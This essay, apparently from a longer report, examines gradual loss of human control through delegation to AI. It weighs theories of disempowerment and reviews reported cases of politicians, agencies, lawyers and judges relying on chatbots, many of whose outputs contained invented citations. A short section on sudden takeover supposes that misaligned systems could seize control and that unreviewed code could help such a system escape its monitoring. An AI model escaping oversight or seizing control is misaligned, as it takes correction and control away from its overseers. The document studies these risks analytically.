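Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. The minister may be in control when the pensioners are not, and a government can lose control of one allowance without losing control of its budget. Under their definition, people can also lose control because AI disrupts what they were doing, even if the AI gains no control itself and is far from superintelligent.

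*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) takes a similar view of skills. It uses the term "governable dependence" for reliance on AI that people can observe, suits their role, and preserves the abilities the role still requires. A lawyer may safely forget how to format a citation, but she must still be able to tell whether a judgment supports her client, because she is responsible for the brief. Dependence of this kind is not a step toward losing control, so the amount people delegate is a poor measure of the danger unless we also know which abilities they have kept.

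### Whether society would push back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state, the economy or culture to correct a problem in one of the others can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone else. People then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. If the government regulates AI-generated media to protect culture, it gains power over what its citizens see and hear. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

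Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out much of how societies behave. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of human control but none that slows it down, and they depict a society that moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, because people respond to what they believe a technology will do to them as well as to what it has already done. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. People who expect AI to take away their jobs or political influence could likewise organize against it before it does either. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break caused by the expectation of powerful AI rather than by the AI itself.

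Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider corrective responses and explain why these might backfire. But they show only that this could happen, without estimating how often it would. Their tobacco example even suggests that correction can eventually work, because many governments restricted smoking despite the industry's money.

Some of the social mechanisms Jedlička himself lists would make delegation harder to reverse, including lock-in, people's attachment to AI systems, and movements that form to oppose other movements. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. The slower ones might preserve skills that others could later relearn from them, or they might hurry to catch up. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly, but less reason to expect people to stop the decline.

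Opposition is most effective while the state and employers still need the people who oppose them. A general strike would do little harm to an economy that runs on AI, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could help a government suppress unrest before it spreads. If Jedlička is right that people will react to the expectation of powerful AI, they may act before they lose this leverage.

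### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the gradual route as a sequence of four stages:

authority over important decisions passes to AI → people's meaningful influence shrinks → realistic ways of restoring it disappear → people are permanently disempowered

They insist that each arrow needs its own evidence. Showing that a government has delegated a great deal establishes the first stage and none of the others. They also give a formula for the total probability of an existential outcome from AI, which in slightly simplified notation is

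P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential outcome: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, or permanent disempowerment. C is a civilization-scale catastrophe related to AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens. The first term covers catastrophes that lead to one of these outcomes. Gradual delegation belongs in the second term, which covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe. The formula follows from the rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it. People commonly estimate the risk from catastrophes alone, which assumes that the second term is zero.

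Their requirement of permanence is strict. They distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability of keeping or regaining it. Influence can be very low while the chance of recovery is good, as in a country under a weak dictatorship. To call a loss permanent, somebody has to explain why every realistic way to recover will stay blocked. Showing that people have not recovered by a certain date is not enough.

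Most examples of costly dependence do not meet this standard. After seven years, the law firm in the worked example can no longer justify the cost of going back, but the state could pay for the training, or new firms could start with lawyers from abroad. The loss would be permanent only if nobody could reverse the arrangement, or if the people able to reverse it never would, which is the captivity that Alfour describes.

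Waiting for proof that a loss of control is permanent would be a bad policy, since the proof might come too late to be useful. Bengio and colleagues' broader definition of loss of control is more practical. Harm short of an existential catastrophe can still ruin many lives, and people can measure how much harder reversal is becoming long before they could prove it impossible.

### Whether a sudden takeover would come first

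Many writers on AI risk still consider a sudden takeover the larger danger. Jedlička describes it as typical of conventional accounts of existential catastrophe from AI. One reason to agree with them is that AI systems may become superhuman before society depends on them, as Scott Alexander's estimates suggest. A misaligned system could then seize control while most institutions still relied on human work.

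The gradual story also has an internal difficulty, because it requires AI systems to run much of the economy and the state for years without taking over. If the systems are misaligned and very capable, it is unclear why they would wait. If they are aligned with their users, those users could ask them for help in preventing the slide. Kulveit and colleagues can answer the second point with the problem of the two firms, in which an AI faithfully advising either firm separately would tell it to stop checking. A firm could still ask for help in negotiating a binding agreement with its rival, but the agreement's success would depend on the institutions that enforce it, and they may also be delegating decisions to AI.

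Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI can weaken protection against a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. How much protection is lost depends on which work is delegated. Unreviewed code at an AI laboratory could help a misaligned system escape its monitoring, whereas briefs that lawyers haven't read mostly harm their clients.

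## Reported cases: politicians and governments

Most politicians known to use language models have asked them for advice or help with wording. In a few cases, mainly in agencies whose work ministers rarely see, a model came close to making the decision itself.

### Asking for a second opinion

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and its French competitor Le Chat. Thanh Danh (2025) quotes him in *AI in government?* as wanting "a second opinion". He asked what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. This is delegation at the first level, and he said it did not replace political decisions. He described only the kinds of questions he asked, so nobody outside his office can tell whether an answer ever changed his mind.

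Most of the reactions Euronews collected were critical. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, worried that sensitive information could leak. Kristersson's spokesman replied that nothing sensitive went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them only for general analysis and preliminary assessments. This reply did not address the objections of Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University. She argued that a chatbot has no political opinions and only rephrases views from its training, and that people who rely on it for simple things risk becoming too reliant on it. Testing whether Kristersson's reliance grows would take a record of his questions over several years, which nobody has published.

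Dignum also objected that Swedes had not voted for government by ChatGPT. Kristersson was still prime minister on September 7, 2026, when his British counterpart telephoned him, according to *PM call with Prime Minister Kristersson of Sweden* (2026), and a general election was due six days later. Voters could then judge his use of chatbots, but only together with everything else he had done as prime minister.

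In March 2025, *New Scientist* magazine used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. He had also asked which podcasts would bring him the widest audience, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said that he used the technology, but that it was no substitute for advice from officials.

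Only the question about small businesses touched on policy, and ChatGPT's answer could at most have influenced which obstacles Kyle thought of. Still, in *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?*, the London Freelance Branch of a journalists' union asked whether he should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was asking ChatGPT how to get more people to use products like ChatGPT. The question was partly a joke, but a human adviser on OpenAI's payroll would have had to declare that interest.

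Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle in September 2025, and Kanishka Narayan became AI minister the same month. Tech.eu reported from another freedom of information request that neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business by the spring of 2026. Kendall could evidently run the department without consulting ChatGPT herself. She told the BBC that she uses AI "personally rather than at work", and Narayan has used ChatGPT privately for research and background information. This private use may still influence their work as ministers.

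The disclosure also covers only what the two ministers typed themselves. A government spokesperson said that officials use a range of AI tools on work that ministers direct, and that ministers make the final decisions. One of the tools, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. A minister who never opens a chatbot may therefore base a decision on a summary that a model helped to produce, possibly without knowing it.

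American politicians have disclosed less about their use of AI. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* reports that President Donald Trump confirmed to journalists that he uses AI but, when asked how, replied, "I don't want to tell you that." Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told *The Washington Post* that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. This is also a form of advice, and he cannot easily check it while driving. Congress can outvote a senator who is misinformed, but it cannot question a president about AI advice he does not disclose.

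### Gemini and the South Korean cabinet

South Korean president Lee Jae-myung published an AI model's answer as an argument in a constitutional dispute. The dispute was about Kim Ji-yong, chief of the new Serious Crime Investigation Agency, attending a cabinet meeting on October 20, 2026. The agency had opened on October 2 under a reform that took away prosecutors' power to investigate independently. Opposition politicians objected that the president and his ministers might one day be suspects, so an investigator who met them every week would not look independent. According to interior ministry figures cited by Kang (2026) in a report for the broadcaster SBS, no prosecutor general had attended cabinet in the 25 years from 2000.

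The next day Lee posted a text on X under the heading "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI model. The answer, which Segye Ilbo (2026) quoted at length, dismissed the objection as unconstitutional and as sophistry. It argued as follows:

1. The constitution gives executive power to a government headed by the president.
2. The Government Organization Act lets the president direct the heads of all central administrative agencies, and the new agency is one of them.
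3. The heads of important agencies may attend cabinet and speak there if the prime minister designates them.
4. It is therefore contradictory to accept that the president supervises the agency but to bar its chief from the official meeting.

This establishes at most that Kim was allowed to attend, while much of the criticism was that he should not. Baek, Kim and Hong (2026), writing for the news agency Newspim, asked Korean experts about Gemini's claim. Choi Hyun-sun, a professor of public administration, agreed that the law permits such attendance. Cha Jin-a, a law professor at Korea University, also thought the president could invite the agency's chief. But she considered the old practice of staying away worth keeping, because attendance badly damages trust in the neutrality of investigations. Gemini's answer excluded the possibility that an invitation can be lawful but unwise.

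The dates suggest that Gemini did not settle anything. Lee had already told his cabinet on October 13 that sharing the government's general direction was very important, and Kim had taken his seat before the post appeared. The presidential office said that Lee had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Lee gave a different explanation on October 22, writing that he had quoted Gemini to make his critics feel how elementary their mistake was, not out of ignorance (OhmyNews, 2026).

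On either account, a person made the decision and the model supplied the wording and legal reasoning he used to defend it in public, which is the second level of delegation. In a report for Newspim on the day of the post, Park Chan-je (2026) attributed whole sentences of Gemini's answer to Lee himself.

A spokesman for the main opposition party asked whether a president should rely on Gemini rather than the Constitutional Court and the government's legislation office on such a serious legal question (Bae, 2026). Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker from the same party, asked Gemini about the issue herself and got a warning that attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. Another lawmaker got an answer from Gemini that it was improper to justify important state business by asking Gemini. Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler,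 researchers quoted in the Korea Times, point out that chatbots can give different answers to the same question. One answer that supports a politician's position is therefore weak evidence that the position is right.

Opposition members also challenged the attendance during parliament's annual audit of the government, while ruling party members defended it as necessary for coordination, according to The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026). Kim told them that he would consult the interior ministry on whether to continue. Lee's press secretary promised that cabinet would not discuss individual investigations, The Korea Times' *Presidential office denies investigation chief's Cabinet meeting attendance compromises impartiality* (2026) reported. By November 3, Kim had attended all three cabinet meetings since his appointment, by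 OhmyNews' count. Parliament could question the decision but did not change it, because the president disagreed and the ruling party backed him. Parliament would have faced the same obstacle if Lee had consulted a law professor instead of an AI model.

An older remark of Lee's bears more directly on dependence than the Gemini dispute, which drew much more attention but concerned a decision he had already made. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that, before he took office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. If a president keeps that habit, his aides get less practice at the work and fewer chances to contradict him.

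### Drafts and the errors left in them

On November 13, 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT to work on a speech Burnham was to give in Wales the next day. The aide had shown the chatbot two versions of a passage. According to The Journal's *Burnham writes 'most' of his speeches, Downing Street says*, ChatGPT recommended the version that moved from miners to their families and then to the wider community, and suggested ways to make the speech more emotive. Downing Street said that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft.

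Burnham's final speech dwelt on working men's clubs, choirs and trade unions, close to the theme ChatGPT had praised, but that theme was already in the draft that ChatGPT was given. LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI* reports that his team did not use ChatGPT's suggestions, and Politis (2026), a Cypriot newspaper, found no proof that the final text contained its wording. On the known facts, this case is therefore at the first level. It made headlines partly because the aide was drinking prosecco. The following Wednesday, Burnham joked in parliament that, according to ChatGPT, he would have further meetings later that day.

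The staff of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress from Florida, left text by Anthropic's model Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defense bill. Luna defended their use of AI. Other members could still read the amendment and vote against it, so the risk is that some would read only the summary.

*Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a Brazilian city councillor who got the first AI-written law passed in 2023, without asking anyone's permission to use a model. It also describes a project in Ohio that has used AI over five years to revise the state's whole administrative code and remove millions of words that its leaders considered outdated or redundant. Schneier and Sanders do not think the project is sinister, but they point out that a government could use the same method to remove every rule that burdens business or protects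 a particular group.

They use this to make a wider argument that new leaders usually struggle to impose their will on a large civil service but can easily change the instructions of a model that does its work. On this view, delegation to AI strengthens whoever controls the instructions, so the public, rather than the government, loses out. The argument also gives less reason to fear a point of no return, because the next government can rewrite the instructions just as easily. It would have a harder time replacing officials who had been dismissed.

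US federal agencies may also be starting to delegate the drafting of regulations to AI models. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini to draft rules, and that officials had told staff the model could do most of the writing. Some employees were alarmed, because these rules cover matters such as aviation safety. Whoever drafts a rule, the agency must normally publish the proposal and consider comments before the rule takes effect, and a court can strike it down if the agency cannot justify it. These checks work less well if agencies produce drafts faster than outsiders can read them, or if officials also delegate reading the comments to a model.

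In October 2025 West Midlands Police, a British force, included an unchecked AI error in a report advising a safety group in Birmingham to keep supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv out of a match at Aston Villa. The report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told members of parliament that his force did not use AI and blamed an internet search. In January 2026 he corrected himself in a letter to parliament's Home Affairs Committee, saying that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

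The safety group, not Copilot, banned the supporters. It acted on police advice that contained several errors, including a match that Copilot had invented. The invented match entered a draft, and neither the police nor the group caught it. Questioning in Parliament eventually exposed the mistake, which contributed to the end of a chief constable's career. By then, Aston Villa had already played its November 6 match without the visiting supporters. Parliament's scrutiny helped hold the police to account but, as Wiener had feared, it came too late for the people affected by the decision.

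### Contracts, grants and tenders

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team Trump had set up, used a language model to sort Department of Veterans Affairs contracts. ProPublica obtained the code and instructions a DOGE engineer had written, and described them that June. The program gave the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the department could do without that contract. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that officials could cancel them. It also misread the value of many contracts, putting some small ones at $34 million each.

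The department replied that its staff had reviewed the contracts before canceling any. ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of the contracts on the model's list. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. The model only gave advice if the staff seriously reviewed each contract, but if they mostly approved its list, the model decided and they signed off, which is the third level. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing how long the reviewers spent and how often they overruled the model.

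DOGE staff used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. They pasted in short descriptions of projects and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They asked for answers of under 120 characters that began with yes or no. This became public because scholarly associations sued over the cancellations and their lawyers could question the staff under oath. Political appointees had already decided to end grants of this type, but ChatGPT's answers helped determine which projects the policy covered.

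A lawsuit can reveal how the decision to cancel a contract or grant was made and restore the money, so the decision is legally reversible. But a project may have dismissed its researchers by the time a court rules. The people harmed by a cancellation also know that something has happened and have a reason to sue, unlike those harmed by a speech draft.

In Albania, an AI system called Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's website for public services. On September 11, 2025, prime minister Edi Rama announced that it would be his minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, described Diella's task as assessing every bid for a public contract independently and objectively. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* called the appointment a leap from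 helper to decision-maker, but added that procurement would not be left exclusively to Diella.

Rama claimed less than the title implied. He promised tenders "100% free of corruption", but he also said his government was handing over only the fast processing of data, not final decisions, as El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reported. Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London, an expert on law in the region, described the job as spotting irregularities and checking whether companies qualify to bid. He thought it was too early to judge the results.

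Later government statements suggest that there were few results to judge. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to the government Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Two months later Rama announced that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin, in a speech reproduced in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. More than a year after Diella's appointment, AI had yet to enter the process it was supposed to oversee, and neither statement shows that Diella has awarded a contract.

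Rama wants Diella to oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets, and the examination and evaluation of bids. It would also assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. The agency promises in its summary that decisions will remain human, but whoever writes the specifications can determine who is able to bid at all. The official who signs the award could check it properly only by going back over the earlier steps. If nobody has time for that, Albania will have reached the third level even though its government truthfully reports that a person decides.

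The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have since placed the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. The allegations concern people rather than anything Diella did, and the case shows that prosecutors can still act against the officials behind such a system. It is less certain that a court could reconstruct what the system had done. Lutfi Dervishi, an Albanian political scientist, complained in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* that there was no information about how Diella works, and warned that a corrupt administration could feed it manipulated data.

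### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Most of these cases became public by luck or by choice. Kristersson and Lee disclosed theirs themselves, a stranger happened to sit near Burnham's aide, and Luna's staff forgot to delete something. Mistakes and embarrassments become public this way far more often than uneventful work does.

Reported cases can make AI in government look both more prone to failure and much rarer than it is. In an example with invented numbers, officials use a model 10,000 times and 100 of the results contain a serious mistake. If one mistake in five becomes public, but only one uneventful use in a thousand, newspapers can report 20 mistakes and about 10 uneventful uses. Two thirds of the known cases are then failures, although only 1% of all uses were. The public has heard of about 30 of the 10,000 uses and doesn't know about the other 80 mistakes.

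The law on disclosure adds to the distortion. The Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) recounts that the British government at first refused *New Scientist*'s request for Kyle's history because it would have included conversations in a personal capacity. The government released the records only after the reporter, Chris Stokel-Walker, limited his request to questions Kyle had asked in an official capacity. The New World notes that a minister's search history stays private, on the ground that a search produces no new information. A minister who asks a search engine the same question may therefore leave no record that a reporter can obtain, even if a model writes the answer at the top of the page. Irish lawyers think their country's law could cover officials' use of chatbots.

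Governments publish some of their uses of AI. The Biden administration listed more than 2,000 across federal agencies in 2024. Schneier and Sanders think such lists cover only a small part of actual use, because governments tend to disclose the uses that they have vetted best or that are least controversial. Many officials are also free to use AI without asking anyone, and their employers may have given them little guidance. About a month after the Kyle story broke, the Scottish Government (2025) told someone who had asked that it had sent officials and ministers no guidance about ChatGPT since the story.

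## Reported cases: lawyers and judges

Courts leave a better record of delegation than governments do. Lawyers have to file what they write, their opponents look for faults in it, and a judge who finds an invented source can write a public order about it. By October 2026 one researcher had listed more than 2,000 court decisions about hallucinated material.

### How an invented citation reaches a court

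The legal citation "908 F.3d 49" refers to page 49 of volume 908 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints the decisions of US federal appeal courts. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who compiles the list, explains that because citations always have the same format, a language model can easily write one for a case that never existed. He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to look it up.

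If the widow's lawyer lets a model draft her appeal, there are five chances to do so:

1. The lawyer can look up each case when she reads the draft.
2. A clerk or junior colleague can compare every citation and quotation with the published decision.
3. The lawyer who signs the brief can refuse until somebody has done this. In US federal courts, a signature certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law.
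4. The opposing lawyer has to read the cases in order to answer them.
5. The judge, or a law clerk who assists the judge, can look them up before ruling.

The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors from court cases and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations (summarized in Legal Reader, 2026). Invented cases may be the largest group partly because they are the easiest to catch. A simple database search can expose an invented case, but a reader has to search the text of the real decision to find a false quotation, and has to understand the decision to notice that it was misdescribed.

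The danger became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists at least four earlier incidents, the oldest from Brazil in April 2023. In *Mata*, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged these, the plaintiff's lawyers filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

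Castel attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main databases of American law, at first copied the case's full text, with links to other cases that did not exist. Within days they had replaced the text with an unsearchable image. Only one other court has cited the fake case since, in an order disciplining another lawyer.

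### Three failures to check

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer delegated the checking as well as the research. Two toy companies had sued Affable Avenue and other businesses in New York for trademark infringement and for helping to sell stolen goods. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that at least 13 of the cases the brief cited did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He emailed Feldman a list within two days. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected version. MacMull refused, and a few days later he told the court about the errors.

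In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, 14 of the 60 cases Feldman cited did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla pieced together how he had worked. He found cases through Google, then used AI to review the brief three times, with the research service vLex, the citation checker Paxton AI, and then AI again. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go. He admitted under oath that he had never fully checked the citations himself.

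Feldman suggested that the AI reviewers had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had failed to verify them. On either account, three rounds of AI review left 14 invented cases in the brief. Feldman had told MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations, and running such tools repeatedly does not make up for the missing verification.

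When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he responded with a passage about the scribes of ancient Assyria and a quotation that he attributed to the *Mata* ruling but that came from a law firm's article about it. Two weeks before his hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had cited the real *Himmelstein* decision correctly in an earlier letter, so this error isn't evidence that he had lost the ability to find the decision.

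On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, so it lost without a ruling on its arguments. This was the harshest penalty in the case, although the client had not written the brief. In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). She had reduced MacMull's fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practiced alone and had limited means.

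A human check can also fail because somebody changes the draft afterward. In a personal injury case against the retailer Lowe's, a Louisiana lawyer had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk who reviewed it found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations in it that misrepresented earlier decisions or did not appear in them.

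*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces Edwards's order of May 18, 2026. Edwards praised the lawyer's candor but found his trust in Claude "difficult to fathom", fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer promised that a person with a law degree would check every citation before he filed another brief. One lawyer proves little about the profession, but this one had seen the model fail on the same brief and still did not read its next attempt. Edwards nevertheless granted part of the motion. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report The Straits Times carried, that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

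Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm that advises OpenAI, had many more people and rules to rely on. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek reported that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

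Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologized to the judge on April 18. He wrote that the firm requires AI training and tells its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The people who prepared the motion had not followed these rules, and the firm's ordinary citation review had missed the errors too. The firm made about 40 corrections to several documents. Some were ordinary human mistakes, which a careful review should also have found.

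In Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026), Joe Patrice suspects that lawyers read a draft less critically when it looks finished. That would be automation bias, but he admits he does not know how much of the firm's work AI did. He also notes that the liquidators, who are trying to recover money for fraud victims, lost a couple of weeks.

Lawyers can also trust a colleague too much. In Kansas, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed them without checking them. A judge fined the four a total of $12,000.

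### Rulings with AI errors

Two US federal judges issued rulings in the summer of 2025 that contained AI errors. Both explained the errors that October in letters to the head of the courts' administrative office, after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a June 30 opinion in a securities case, although he had banned such use. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a July 20 order that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, among other errors.

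Each judge wrote that an early draft of his ruling had gone out without the usual review. Neither said whether he had read the draft first. If neither had, the parties were for a time subject to rulings that no judge had read.

Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors. Wingate replaced his order after three days. Neals's opinion in the New Jersey case stood for three weeks before defense counsel wrote to him about it, and he then put his ban on AI in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. At least in a single judge's office, people could go back to checking by hand as soon as they decided to.

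Wingate maintained that the mistakes had not affected his core legal reasoning. The appeal court was not convinced, and on October 22, 2026, it threw out the injunction and gave the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The appeal judges wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The remark is sarcastic, but readers of a ruling really cannot tell which parts of its reasoning came from a model.

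An Oklahoma state judge has also admitted using ChatGPT for research and citing two nonexistent cases in an order. Such incidents are too few to show how judges generally use AI. A survey of federal judges and a Pakistani trial of a tool called JudgeGPT offer better evidence.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Most claims that hallucinated citations are spreading rely on Charlotin's database. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, but he includes some decisions in which the alleged use of AI was never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Other people send him cases, and Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) cautions that he does not openly document how he collects the data.

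The figures below show how his total has grown. They come from his page in May 2026, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Social Science Space, KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* and Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI.

| Date | Cases listed worldwide |
|---|---|
| Around the end of May 2025 | 129 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 |
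| April 2026 | more than 1,200 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

Charlotin added about three cases a day from late May to mid-December 2025, nearly five a day from then until mid-May 2026, and about five a day from then until October. In April he said the rate was still increasing, but these figures suggest that it has since levelled off. Legal Reader reports 574 cases in American courts in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. That could still fit a plateau if the pace rose steeply during 2025 and then stayed high. The apparent plateau may also reflect how quickly Charlotin can add cases, since he may enter a decision long after a court has made it.

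Separate counts suggest that Charlotin's figures are of the right order of magnitude. He listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026. By June 5, Lexis had put warnings about hallucinated citations on 889 American decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library.

About 60% of those cases involved people who represented themselves. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* counted 38 decisions in the United Kingdom, 21 involving people without lawyers and 10 involving lawyers. Somebody who cannot afford a lawyer and asks ChatGPT for help has no professional skill to lose, and may have no access to a legal database. If the 60% share still held in October, only about 600 of the 1,492 American cases then on the list concerned lawyers.

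These figures don't measure how often lawyers or their opponents file invented citations, because nobody has counted all the filings from which the cases came. At the pace of early 2026, American courts would record about 1,150 cases a year. The next table divides assumed numbers of filings by that figure. The second column assumes that courts catch and record every faulty filing, and the third assumes that they record one in 20.

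| Assumed filings per year that cite earlier cases | Faulty share if courts record all | Faulty share if courts record one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 870 | 1 in 44 |
| 10 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 440 |
| 50 million | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

The same 1,150 cases could therefore mean that one filing in 44 contains hallucinated material, or one in 44,000. The growth in cases is just as hard to interpret. If the number of filings drafted with AI quadrupled between 2025 and 2026 while recorded cases slightly more than doubled, the share of AI-drafted filings with a recorded error would have fallen by almost half, because lawyers were checking more carefully or the models had improved. If AI use stayed the same, the doubling would mean that lawyers had become more careless or courts better at catching errors.

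### Whether sanctions show control working

Courts have responded. In the disciplinary order *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, warned lawyers to read everything they cite, whether or not AI drafted it. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Another federal appeal court fined two lawyers $15,000 each, and in March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700.

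But such penalties are unusual. Recorded fines totaled a little over $1.15 million by mid-2026, or about $1,000 for each American case since the start of 2025. At $575 an hour, the rate Failla accepted as reasonable for MacMull, $1,000 pays for less than two hours of checking. A lawyer who considered only the fine could save money by not checking, like the two law firms in the earlier example. James Rubinowitz, a New York attorney who lectures on AI in courts, told The Daily Record (2026) that lawyers have no incentive to slow down unless courts impose real consequences.

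Besides being fined, a lawyer can lose clients and a reputation, but these risks do not always seem to be enough to prevent repeat cases. The large firm Gordon Rees adopted a citation-checking policy after one of its lawyers filed invented citations in 2025. It faced a new accusation within months, according to Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026).

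Every sanction shows that a check inside a law office failed and that somebody outside it caught the mistake. Those outside catches are a good sign for human control, provided that outsiders keep reading the filings. When Failla awarded MacMull his fees, she reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations. Lawyers can't do that reliably if both sides have delegated their reading. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock of Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a contract case because both had cited cases that did not exist. She fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from appearing in her court for two years.

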